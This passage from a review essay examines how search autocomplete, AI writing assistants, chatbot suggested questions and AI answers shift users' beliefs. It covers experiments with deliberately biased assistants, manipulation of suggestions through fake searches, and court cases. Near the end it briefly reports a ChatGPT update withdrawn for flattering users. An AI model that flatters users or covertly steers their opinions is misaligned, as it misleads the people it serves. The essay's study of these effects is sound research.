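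These correlations are weak. Even for the highest of these, 0.24, people's beliefs account for only about 6% of the variation in how their queries leaned. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed, so most of the bias seems to be unintentional.

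The effects of the assigned queries are much larger, and Leung and Urminsky checked that the search results caused them. They showed 251 people the same balanced page about caffeine but told each person that it came from a query about benefits, risks or both. The label made no clear difference to people's opinions, which suggests that a query has little effect on beliefs apart from the results it brings up. The SSE experiments lacked this kind of control. But "caffeine health risks" is a mild phrase, and an accusation against a named person might work differently.

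The difference in opinion also affected what people did. In a laboratory study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

The effect was smaller when people wrote their own questions about food. In that study, 674 participants each wrote a query about a food, and the researchers' search engine secretly returned results about either its benefits or its risks. Beliefs averaged 4.30 on a seven-point scale among people shown benefits and 3.62 among those shown risks. The paper reports this gap as 1.97 standard deviations, but its other statistics imply about 0.35.

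All these studies assigned people to one-sided material, so they cannot show how much people limit themselves when they search freely. To test this, Leung and Urminsky had 751 people write a query about caffeine. Half then used their own query, and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Beliefs before the search predicted beliefs afterwards in both groups, with a coefficient of 0.64 for people using their own query and 0.55 for those using the broad one. Broader results therefore weakened this link slightly. The direction of people's own queries accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Most of the persistence in beliefs had other causes. One plausible cause is that people had reasons for their beliefs that a single search did not overturn.

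### Chatbots and broader answers

Opinions differed according to the query even though ChatGPT's replies also mentioned the other side, which might be expected to weaken the effect. Asked about the health benefits of caffeine, for example, ChatGPT also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The difference in opinion was about half a standard deviation for three of the four topics. The printed figure of 0.1 for caffeine can't be right, because the paper describes it as highly significant, and a difference that small would not be significant with about 200 people.

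ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and participants read a single reply and could not ask a follow-up question. Leung and Urminsky also tried a version of Microsoft's Bing that used the newer GPT-4. Bing sometimes broadened a query by itself, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but a study with 296 people again found the effect for caffeine.

Prompting people to correct for the wording of their queries helped only partly. In one study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. When the researchers asked beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs, the gap between the two groups was 0.87 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.67 when the question came afterwards. Asking beforehand nearly halved the gap, though few people would think to ask themselves this question. In a smaller study of 130 people,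 searching again did not help.

Changing the answers shifted beliefs without any effort from users. In one study, 793 people asked their own questions about whether thinking abilities change with age, using one of two chatbots built on ChatGPT. One was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with several perspectives. Both gave answers of about 250 words. Average beliefs about these changes were more positive with the balanced chatbot, at 3.98 against 3.40. A similar study with 770 people and search results found 3.88 against 3.28. Users rated the broader answers as no less useful or relevant.

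The broader answers did not necessarily leave people better informed. Both studies compared average opinions after the search, and an opinion can move in the wrong direction. If the most accurate answer is that some mental abilities decline with age, a chatbot that gives equal space to both sides may mislead people. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results dilute misinformation for people whose queries would have led to it, but also expose people who would otherwise have missed it.

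### How much a suggestion can change belief

In the caffeine study, people who searched for "caffeine health risks" ended up 0.92 points lower on the seven-point scale than people who searched for benefits and risks together. As a rough estimate, if 5% of people accept the narrower query as a suggestion when they would otherwise have searched broadly, the average belief of all users falls by less than 0.05 points. The change matters to the people who accept the suggestion but would be hard to detect in a whole population after one search. Repetition could make it larger, or it could fade within days, but none of these studies followed people for long enough to find out.

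A full loop also requires the changed belief to alter later queries. The correlations between beliefs and queries are the best evidence for this, and they suggest a weak link. In the caffeine study, the 0.92 points equal 0.6 standard deviations of belief. With a correlation of 0.13, that would shift the direction of a person's next query by about 0.08 standard deviations. Even this estimate assumes that beliefs cause the difference in wording, but people with different beliefs may also differ in what they know and want to find out.

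A suggestion can also broaden a search. Someone about to type "caffeine health risks" might accept "caffeine benefits and risks" instead. Leung and Urminsky judged 26% of 73 common Google queries about caffeine to be narrow, compared with 25% of the queries their participants wrote. A list based on popularity might therefore contain about the same share of one-sided queries as people would write themselves. But if everyone sees the same list, its one-sided suggestions will often conflict with a user's beliefs, which should weaken the link between beliefs and queries. A list that adapts to each user's past searches could strengthen that link.

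## How outsiders, companies and courts have altered suggestions

Outsiders can change a search engine's suggestions by submitting fake searches, which go into the query log with the real ones. The company that runs the engine can hide suggestions, and a court can order it to. Hiding a suggestion doesn't remove the searches that produced it from the log.

### Fake searches

In May 2017, Google's suggestions for "online backup free download" included "strongvault", a backup program that installed adware and hijacked the browser. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018) report in *Game of Missuggestions* that it appeared because someone had manipulated autocomplete to promote it. They found businesses that sell this service, which use large numbers of fake searches to make a client's phrase look popular.

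To find out how common this was, the researchers collected 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo. They had no access to query logs, so they looked for signs of manipulation in the suggestions themselves. Planted suggestions are often oddly specific and have little to do with what the user typed. One program checked for these traits and flagged about a million suggestions. A second program examined the search results for each flagged suggestion, because faking searches is much easier than filling reputable websites with pages about a product. The researchers classed more than 383,000 suggestions as manipulated, including at least 0.48% of those from Google.

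The researchers report that their detector had a precision of 96.23% and a recall of 95.63%, meaning that about 96 of every 100 suggestions it flagged were manipulated and that it found about 96 of every 100 manipulated ones. But they had only 150 confirmed cases of manipulation and 300 legitimate suggestions to learn from, and they acknowledge that the results were hard to validate. From a sample, they estimated that 95% of the flagged suggestions promoted unpopular products, as the confirmed cases did. This is encouraging, but legitimate suggestions for a small company with a few real customers might look much the same.

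The 0.48% is also a share of the suggestions collected, so a suggestion that few people see counts as much as one shown to millions.

Planted phrases typically stayed in the suggestions for 34 days. It isn't clear how much real users helped keep them there. Under the lock-in model with an acceptance rate of 5%, a phrase nobody would type unprompted can stay at the top if no rival has an unprompted share above about 5%. A planted phrase might therefore remain after the fake searches stop, but Wang and colleagues could not see when each campaign ended.

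Some campaigns try to remove a suggestion instead. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that companies offer Mechanical Turk workers small payments to search for particular terms by hand, hoping to push an unwelcome suggestion down the list. Because real people make these searches, they are presumably harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

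### What Google hides

Google's current policies exclude suggestions that are dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit or vulgar, along with terrorist content, violence and gore. There are four further rules for autocomplete:

- **Elections:** no suggestion that could be read as a position for or against a political figure or party, or as a claim about voting or the integrity of an election.
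- **Health:** no potentially hazardous medical claims.
- **Named people:** no disparaging or sensitive terms next to a person's name.
- **Serious accusations:** no suggestion that accuses a person or group of "serious malevolent acts" without well-established or expert evidence.

Google has a lot of discretion because it may make exceptions for artistic, educational, historical, documentary or scientific material, and for anything that helps people understand current events.

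Automated systems try to block these suggestions before anyone sees them. They also hold back suggestions that are unlikely to lead to reliable pages, such as rumours after a major news event. If something gets through, staff can remove it along with close variations. A user can report a suggestion by pressing and holding it, but Google says only that it looks at the report and "might not remove the prediction". Legal complaints have a separate form.

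These rules have grown over time. Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant's Autocomplete Suggestions Work* described an earlier filter that removed hateful suggestions only if they were about a "protected" group, a term Google's help page did not define. Google still suggested "I hate my mom". When Google expanded its policies in 2018, it said it would not catch every inappropriate prediction among the billions made each day.

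### What the filters miss

In the best-known audit of stereotypes in autocomplete, *Why do white people have thin lips?* (2013), Baker and Potts typed beginnings such as "why are blacks" into Google and collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 social groups. (Hiemstra mistakenly describes these suggestions as more than 2,500 query prefixes.) Black people, gay people and men attracted the most negative stereotypes, according to *In the press*, a summary from CASS, Baker's research centre.

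Baker and Potts thought a feedback loop was likely, though they did not claim that everyone who reads a stereotyping question will come to believe the stereotype. In a passage quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*, they argue that people will click more often on frequent questions, which will then keep appearing. Their audit could not test this because it recorded Google's suggestions but not people's clicks.

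Later audits found that Google had stopped offering some suggestions, leaving large gaps. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, found autocomplete disabled for groups that are frequent targets of abuse, including Black and Jewish people. Most of the study's offensive examples came from Yahoo. Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, also found Yahoo more permissive than Google and DuckDuckGo. Across the three engines, moderation was heavy for sexual orientation, religion, politics and ethnicity, but lighter for age and gender, where derogatory stereotypes remained.

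In November 2023, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues tried questions of the form "Why are [group] so" for 146 groups on Google and Baidu, the main Chinese search engine (*A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, 2024). Google suggested nothing for any of the seven groups defined by sexual orientation. It offered suggestions for about half of the 47 nationalities and for 9 of 30 ethnic and regional groups. Of the 734 suggestions Google returned, 389 had a different question or a different group. The researchers used GPT-4 to classify the rest, and it labelled more than half as negative in every category except nationality. Baidu offered suggestions for more of the questions and had more negative suggestions in most categories.

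The wording of the test probably explains part of this result. "Why are millennials so" sounds like the start of a complaint, and people rarely use such questions to ask about a group's good qualities. The audit shows that negative stereotypes get past the filters, but not that most of Google's suggestions about these groups are negative. Liu and colleagues also say they could not tell whether the altered questions came from moderation or from users' past searches.

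It can be hard to tell from a suggestion's wording whether it is harmful. For *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024) collected 241 suggestions about four racial groups from YouTube, which Google owns. Some were plainly insulting, such as "black people can't hear smoke detectors", which led to videos mocking Black people as lazy. Others were ambiguous, such as "how often should a black man wash his hair". The researchers classed it under personal hygiene and saw a possible stereotype in it, but acknowledged that Black people may have been looking for advice on textured hair. The top video for "Black woman can't buy a dress", which reads like an insult, shows a shop assistant mistreating a Black customer. A filter based only on wording would hide suggestions that lead to criticism of racism as well as racist ones.

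The mix of topics can also create bias, even when no single suggestion breaks a rule. "Divorce" and "ministry of labour" are both acceptable after a politician's name, but a list mostly about the politician's private life gives a different impression from one mostly about their work. In February 2022, for *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) entered the names of 55 German politicians into Google, then entered each suggestion as a new query, repeating this for up to eight levels and collecting 21,407 suggestions.

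The study found small differences in topic by gender, party and office, but none of these factors explained much more than 10% of the variation. With so many comparisons, some of the differences may be due to chance. The largest were that current ministers had more political suggestions and former ministers had more personal ones, which probably reflects their jobs more than Google.

### The defence that users typed it

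Several people and organisations have taken Google to court over suggestions. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* describes a French case, reported in January 2010, about the distance-learning provider CNFDI. Google had been suggesting "arnaque", roughly "scam", after the provider's name. Google argued that its algorithm used real searches and that users had typed "cnfdi arnaque". An appeals court held Google responsible for its suggestions and ordered it to remove the word.

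Hiemstra's paper briefly describes two other cases that Google lost. In an Italian case reported in April 2011, Google had suggested the words for "con man" and "fraud" after a plaintiff's name. In March 2012, the BBC reported that a Japanese court had ordered Google to disable suggestions about a man. He said they linked him to crimes he had nothing to do with and had kept him from finding work.

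On 14 May 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google was generally liable for an autocomplete suggestion only once it knew that the suggestion unlawfully violated someone's rights. The company did not have to check every suggestion in advance. BBC News, as quoted in CASS's *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’*, made the ruling sound broader, reporting that Google "must ensure terms generated by auto-complete are not offensive or defamatory".

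Google's defence may have been true but incomplete. Some people probably did search for "cnfdi arnaque" without prompting, and no Google employee had to write the phrase. But once it is on the list of suggestions, some people search for it because they saw it there. Even an accurate count of searches would show only that people had wondered whether CNFDI was a scam, and someone who had never wondered could still read the suggestion as an accusation. The French court could therefore accept Google's account of how the phrase got there and still hold the company responsible for displaying it.

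A lawsuit over suggestions can also increase searches for the suggested phrases. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google for defamation over suggestions that linked her name to prostitution. Haak and Schaer write that the publicity led people to search for these phrases and click on them even more. This is very plausible, but they give no figures. Many of the extra searches would presumably have come from people who had read about the case, and Google would have logged these searches even if it had hidden the suggestions immediately.

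### Hiding a suggestion and correcting the data

Suppose 100 people a week type the name of a school, and 4 of them would add "scam" without prompting. The engine suggests that phrase first, and 5 people accept it. If 4% of the other 95 type it themselves, the log gains an average of 8.8 searches for the phrase each week instead of 4. After ten weeks it has 88, which is 48 more than if the engine had hidden the suggestion from the start.

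If the company now hides the phrase, new searches for it fall back to 4 a week. This protects the school and also keeps later data cleaner. But the 88 old searches are still in the log, so if the company relaxed its filter, an engine that counts all past searches could put the phrase back at the top. Hiding the phrase also moves another suggestion, perhaps "reviews", into first place, and that suggestion then gets the extra searches.

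Correcting the data means changing the search counts. This works best against fake searches, because the company can delete any it identifies and rank the remaining queries. The 48 extra searches are harder to remove, because the log doesn't show who would have typed the phrase anyway. The other 40 accurately record what people wanted to know, so if the rumour about the school is false, correcting the log won't help. The company has to hide the phrase or take its suggestions from another source, such as the text of web pages.

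### The charge of political bias

When a company hides some suggestions, people can reasonably ask whether it hides them evenly. In the 2016 dispute about Hillary Clinton, critics contrasted Google's flattering suggestions with Yahoo's harsher ones. That June, according to the summary in Hiemstra's paper, Google said it filtered offensive completions for anyone's name. Google later added that it is particularly cautious with names and may hide suggestions that break no rule.

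That explanation accounts for the missing insults without assuming favouritism. But a rule that removes insults and leaves compliments will make every politician's list more flattering, and the politicians who attract the most hostile searches will benefit most. Google's current election policy should reduce this problem because it also bars suggestions in favour of a politician, presumably including "Hillary Clinton is awesome".

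The comparison with Yahoo is weak evidence of bias, since later audits found that Yahoo filtered less in general. A better test would be whether Google hid insults about Clinton more often than equally common insults about her opponents. To run it, outsiders would need to know how often people searched for each phrase, but Google says that autocomplete shouldn't be compared with Google Trends.

Google also points out that its autocomplete policies do not affect search results, and that anyone can still type a full query. This is a good answer to the charge that it censors results, but a weaker one to the charge that it influences what people search for, because the shopping trials showed that people search for different things when they see different suggestions.

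Removing suggestions in response to complaints can produce uneven treatment without any political motive. Google removed "are Jews evil" in December 2016 but left "are Muslims bad", even though the same newspaper article had mentioned both, according to The Forward's *Google Yanks ‘Are Jews Evil?’ Search Suggestion*. A Google spokesperson said the company had acted within hours of being notified and that autocomplete "isn't an exact science". Neither comment explains why Google removed only one of the two suggestions.

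### What users want from moderation

Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular search engine users for *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*. They broadly agreed that companies should remove clearly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content. Many also wanted action against fake news and stereotypes, but found it hard to say where to draw the line or how companies should balance the quality of information against access to different views.

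They mostly held the platforms responsible and expected more moderation from search engines than from social media, but they were losing confidence in how search companies moderate. They wanted to know where each suggestion came from, and when they reported one, they wanted updates and an explanation of the decision. All of them said the reporting tools were hard to find. Google promises to look at reports, which is much less than they asked for.

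Twenty interviews can show what concerns people have but not how common those concerns are among users. Jhaver also writes that repeated exposure to biased suggestions tends to shift people's attitudes, but the experiments on suggestions don't support a claim that strong.

Many participants wanted personal controls, such as a way to block certain words from their own suggestions. These controls would avoid some of the arguments about what a company should block for everyone. They would not have helped CNFDI, though, because the users who saw "arnaque" after its name had no particular reason to block the word.

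## How AI completions, suggested prompts and answers shift opinions

A search suggestion is only a few words long and usually repeats something people have already searched for. Systems built on language models can offer more. A writing assistant can finish a sentence and supply a reason for it, a chatbot can propose the next question, and an AI search page can show a written answer above the results.

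Biased sentence completions have modestly shifted people's opinions, and one-sided answers can have a large effect on people who know almost nothing about a subject. There is much less evidence on suggested questions, and most of it comes from company trials that measure clicks.

### Completing people's sentences

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to praise social media in one assisted group and criticise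 it in the other.

People who wrote without help argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the assistant's side. Some probably just wanted to finish, because the effect was largest among people who took less than 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

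People's opinions shifted less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Survey answers shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, compared with 0.5 for the posts. Someone who read only the posts would therefore have overestimated how far people's views had changed.

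When a writer argued strongly for one side, GPT-3's continuations tended to support that side. To keep them favoring a chosen side, the researchers had to insert a new instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant without such instructions might reinforce what each person already thinks instead of moving everyone the same way.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third read a list of the AI's arguments and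 then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, enough to make a doubtful person slightly less doubtful but not to turn a firm opponent into a supporter. Reading the list of arguments had a smaller effect.

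About 30% of the people given the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This suggests that reading a suggestion can change someone's mind even if they reject it, which Epstein's experiments on search suggestions could not establish. But these people chose to accept nothing, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text. If that happened here too, the people who accepted nothing began further from the AI's position, and comparing them with the control group would understate the shift.

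The finding is hard to apply to a search box because a search suggestion such as "death penalty illegal" contains no argument. By contrast, in an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

The second experiment addressed a weakness in the work of Jakesch and colleagues, who had not asked for people's opinions before the task because stating an opinion can make people stick to it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant used GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used it moved towards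 the AI's position, while the control group did not, so the effect does not depend on one subject or one political direction.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find out why an assistant would persuade people more than a list of the same arguments, but mentioned three possibilities. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, they may infer what they think from their own text, or the arguments may be fresh in their minds. How the arguments were presented could also explain the difference, because the list appeared once, before people began writing, while the assistant kept producing arguments as they wrote. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same sentences at the same moments and letting only half the participants insert the text.

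Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that changing an election's outcome would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. Neither study measured votes, and both used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. A shift of half a point immediately after writing an essay is also weak evidence that someone would vote differently on election day.

### Why warnings failed here but helped in search

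Most people did not notice the bias. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In 2023, 30% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant disagreed with them, but only 10% did when it agreed.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. In Epstein's experiment on search rankings, however, a warning banner nearly halved the effect, and adding labels to each result reduced it further. These results alone don't establish that people can resist a biased ranking but not a biased writing assistant.

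The experiments are too different to support that. The search banner was on the screen while people chose what to read, whereas the writing warnings came before or after the task. A warning that comes after the task cannot affect how someone reads a suggestion during it. Williams-Ceci has wondered whether warnings would work better beside the suggestions.

The search banner also said which candidate the ranking favoured. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman says the researchers told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News compares one of the warnings to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Neither article mentions a warning that told people which way the suggestions leaned, and writers who do not know the direction of a bias will find it hard to correct for it.

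The most important difference is probably that, once warned, searchers could scroll down to the pages for the other candidate, while writers had no opposing suggestions to turn to. The labels led many searchers to scroll down. Writers could ignore the assistant, but in the first experiment even people who accepted none of its words shifted their opinions.

The outcomes also differed, since the searchers chose between two foreign politicians they had barely heard of, while the writers rated their views on American issues they may have thought about for years. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also divided 1,097 people among several groups and four topics, so they could have missed a small benefit from the warnings. A closer match to the search experiment would label each completion with the side it favours and offer another that argues the opposite.

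### How systems produce suggested questions

Chatbots often show a few clickable questions below an answer. These can come from a search engine's log, but a language model can also write questions that nobody has asked before.

In the simplest design, the company gives the model an instruction and the conversation so far. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on suggestions for online shopping, includes one such instruction, which is to write three short follow-up options from the user's perspective. The options should narrow a broad request, or broaden a specific one with alternatives or related questions. The person who writes the instruction therefore decides in advance how the suggestions should steer the conversation.

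Other systems combine a model with a log of past queries. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the Chinese search company Baidu. Its model receives the user's latest question, the assistant's answer, the earlier conversation and a profile that may include the user's age and interests. It also receives queries that other people entered in similar conversations. These queries still influence the suggestions, but the model can rewrite or ignore them.

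Baidu then trains the model to write questions that people will click. A second program learns from 14 days of click records to predict the chance of a click on each question, allowing for its position in the list. The model writes several lists for the same conversation, and the program scores each list by adding up its predicted clicks. Training then shifts the model toward high-scoring lists and away from low-scoring ones. The table shows results for general questions, with click rates relative to the model before this training.

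| What the model learned from | Change in click rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 85.6 |
| Actual clicks | −1.4% | 83.9 |
| Predicted clicks | +60.2% | 65.7 |
| Predicted clicks plus a reward for variety | +70.4% | 86.0 |

Training on actual clicks did not help, which Min and colleagues attribute to noise in people's clicks. Training on predicted clicks worked far better but made the questions in each list more alike, because questions that attract clicks tend to resemble each other. One would expect a popularity loop to cause this narrowing, though here it occurs within a single list. Baidu could prevent it and had a commercial reason to, since the more varied lists also received more clicks.

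As training changes the model, its old click records describe lists it would no longer write, a problem search engines also have. Baidu gives more weight to old lists that the new model is still likely to produce. This makes better use of the records, but they can't show how people would respond to a question that no earlier version offered.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, give clicks a smaller role in a system for one of Alibaba's AI assistants. Each question earns

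score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × predicted chance of a click

A question scores 1 for quality if another language model rates it as meeting every item on a checklist, and 0 otherwise. The system separately rewards lists that cover different aims. "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials" serve the same aim, so offering both adds little.

A suggested question written by a model may have an unprompted share of almost zero, in the sense used for search, because almost nobody would word it that way without seeing it. But many of the people who click it might have asked the same thing in their own words, so the number of clicks again doesn't show how much the list of suggestions changed what people wanted to know.

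### How often people click them, and what follows

Alibaba's system got 48% more clicks in a one-week live test than a model working from instructions alone. The company withheld the click rates as commercially sensitive, so the rate could have risen from about 2% to 3% or from about 20% to 30%. The larger change would affect far more conversations.

The same problem arises with suggestions that appear before a conversation starts. In *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested personalised opening questions in a chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Their program searches summaries of a user's past conversations for subjects the user is likely to return to, and writes opening questions about them. It favours questions that it predicts the user will click and that will lead to more conversations later. In a live test lasting more than a month, clicks rose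 by about 9.4% compared with the existing suggestions, and the share of users who started a conversation rose by about 0.13%.

About 20% of users had been leaving without starting a conversation. A 0.13% increase in the number who did start one adds about one person per thousand users. If 100 users per thousand had clicked a suggestion before, the new questions brought about nine more clicks, and most of those people would have started a conversation anyway. The suggestions would then have mainly affected what they asked, or only how much they typed. But if only 10 per thousand had clicked before, the new questions brought about one more click, which could account for the whole increase in conversations.

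Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WaLLM*, report the absolute rate at which people chose suggested questions. They ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and analysed 11 months of use by 96 people, recruited in Pakistan and Sudan and among African communities in the United States. A model wrote six follow-up questions for each query. When these were available, people chose one as their next action 4.3% of the time.

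The 4.3% figure is close to the acceptance rate of about 5% in the shopping trials, but the similarity means little. The figure includes people who would have asked the question anyway. Users also had to press a button and wait before seeing any suggestions, which would lower the rate. Eight regular users made more than 80% of the queries, so the figure may largely reflect their habits.

When people did ask for suggestions, they chose at least one 64% of the time, and 89% of their choices came from the first two questions. The other four questions were hidden behind another button, so the 89% is weaker evidence of presentation bias than it looks. Eltigani and colleagues point to much higher use in a chatbot for community health workers in India, where related questions opened directly from each reply and made up most of what people asked. How often people use suggestions seems to depend heavily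 on how easy they are to reach.

People can also use a suggestion without following it closely. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), an experiment with AI prompts for online comments, 71.7% of participants used the prompts at least once, but 27.5% of comments departed from them completely.

The WhatsApp study provides some evidence that suggestions steer what people ask about. For almost two months, the chatbot sent everyone a popular question each day. In the 24 hours after a message, users began 56% of sessions by selecting a ready-made question, compared with 16% at other times. Eltigani and colleagues did not choose the message days at random, and the messages came early in the study, when the service was still new to users. But many users were responding to the message itself, since the most common way to begin a session in the first hour after a message was to open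 the answer to the daily question.

None of these studies measured people's beliefs before and after they followed a suggestion. *MetaCues* (2026) comes closest, though it tested cues for critical thinking, not ordinary follow-up questions. In the study, 146 people researched music or social media with an AI search tool. Those who saw the cues were more confident in their opinions afterwards, but they did not clearly search for longer, write longer queries or open more sources. This shows that prompts can affect how sure people feel, but not that they change opinions, and greater confidence is an improvement only if the opinion is well founded.

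A company could test whether suggested questions change beliefs by hiding the suggestions from a random group of users, then comparing the two groups' opinions and the questions they later type. The food-delivery trial compared what people typed with and without recommended queries, but not their opinions.

### One answer instead of a list

A written answer differs more from autocomplete than a suggested question does, because it ends the search for many people. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) studied visits to Google pages with and without an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above some results. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits with an Overview and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits with one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with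 an Overview. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for features of the query. But Google doesn't show Overviews at random, and it may show them more often for questions that need no further reading.

Epstein's group had tested single answers before ChatGPT existed. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans, using the same Australian election as the ranking studies. In two of them, an answer box favouring one candidate appeared above the search results. In the third, participants asked questions of a simulated version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and heard biased answers. They stated their voting preferences before and after.

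The answer boxes shifted preferences by up to 38.6% and could also reduce the time people spent searching and the number of results they opened. One spoken answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%. If these are relative gains, as in the group's other work, a candidate who started with 50 supporters out of 100 would have about 69 after the answer boxes, 70 after one spoken answer and 83 after several.

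These effects are large, but participants in the first experiment rated their familiarity with the candidates at only about 2 out of 10. Prior knowledge would probably weaken the effect of an answer, as it seems to have done in the ranking experiments.

Even a biased list of results leaves the reader some choice. Suppose a search returns ten pages about a proposed law, seven in favour and three against. A person who opens two at random has a 53% chance of reading at least one page against it. Real readers favour the top results, but they also open some of the lower ones, as in the study by Draws and colleagues. Even a reader who opens only the first page can see from the titles that people disagree.

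Suppose a model reads the ten pages and summarises the majority view. The chance of encountering an argument against the law falls from 53% to zero, and nothing on the screen shows that such arguments exist. If the model describes both sides, the chance rises to 100%. A single answer can therefore inform readers better or worse than a list, but the system makes the choice that they would otherwise have made. Readers can take back that choice by opening the cited sources, which few people do, or by asking about the other side, if they know there is one.

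A chatbot that gives one reply cannot alternate or label results as a search engine can, so any balance has to come from what the reply includes and how it presents each claim.

A single answer can correct beliefs as well as distort them. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes a study by Ludolph and colleagues in which people saw information about vaccination in a Google knowledge box. Those who saw an easier-to-understand version knew more afterwards, were less sceptical and more critical of the quality of online information. But an error is harder to spot without other results beside it. In 2018, when a reporter asked Alexa about the trails behind aircraft, it replied that governments were secretly spraying chemicals. On a page of search results, the same claim would probably have appeared near others that contradicted it.

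Eltigani and colleagues judged about 9% of a sample of the WhatsApp chatbot's answers to be inaccurate or misleadingly out of date. In nearly two-thirds of these cases, the user did not correct the chatbot, rephrase the question or request another answer. Most of these unchallenged errors came well into people's use of the service, so early experimentation does not explain them. Some users may have had doubts and checked elsewhere, which the records would not show.

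### Several answers from the same source

Dolan notes that earlier studies found AI can persuade people by writing an essay or debating them directly. In a debate, the system can respond to a user's particular objection, which neither a search result nor an answer box can do. The simulated Alexa was much simpler, because it gave answers with a fixed bias, but its results still show one way a conversation can be more persuasive than a single reply. A person who asks a chatbot three questions gets every answer from the same model, whereas three web pages usually have three different authors. If the model is biased in one direction, the second and third answers can seem to confirm the first.

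Conversation can also narrow what people ask. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people's use of ChatGPT and Google for informal learning. With ChatGPT, people tended to begin with specific, personal questions instead of looking for an overview, and they compared and checked information less. Even when they began broadly, ChatGPT's memory of earlier exchanges could keep them close to their first concerns. The researchers caution that their counts are not measurements, so the study shows how narrowing happens but not how common it is. The narrow search effect in chatbots would make this worse, because an answer to a one-sided question can shift opinions even when it mentions the other side.

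Designers could use follow-up questions to widen such a conversation, as the instruction in *Quality Over Clicks* does for specific requests. But when the same model writes both the answer and the suggested questions, something missing from the answer may also be missing from the suggestions.

The experiments on answer boxes and spoken answers compared preferences before and after a single session, so they don't show how long the changes in opinion last. Dolan reports that the effects of the writing assistant may or may not persist for weeks or build up with repeated use. Duration matters for a feedback loop because an opinion that fades within an hour can influence only the rest of that conversation, while one that lasts for months can affect every question the person asks about the subject in that time.

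## How users' conversations change later AI models

When a chatbot changes a person's opinion, the change becomes part of a feedback loop only if the new opinion gets back to the model and alters later answers. In search, it gets back through the query log. In conversational AI, there are four possible routes: the memory saved in the user's account, ratings and other reactions, chat text that a company uses for training, and text that people publish on the web. These routes can take anywhere from seconds to years.

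Little is known about how much users' conversations influence later AI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that showed how quickly users' approval can push a model towards flattery, but nobody measured whether the update changed users' beliefs. In experiments, a bias has passed from people to an AI and then to other people, but no published study appears to have followed real people through a second round of this loop.

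### Four routes back to the model

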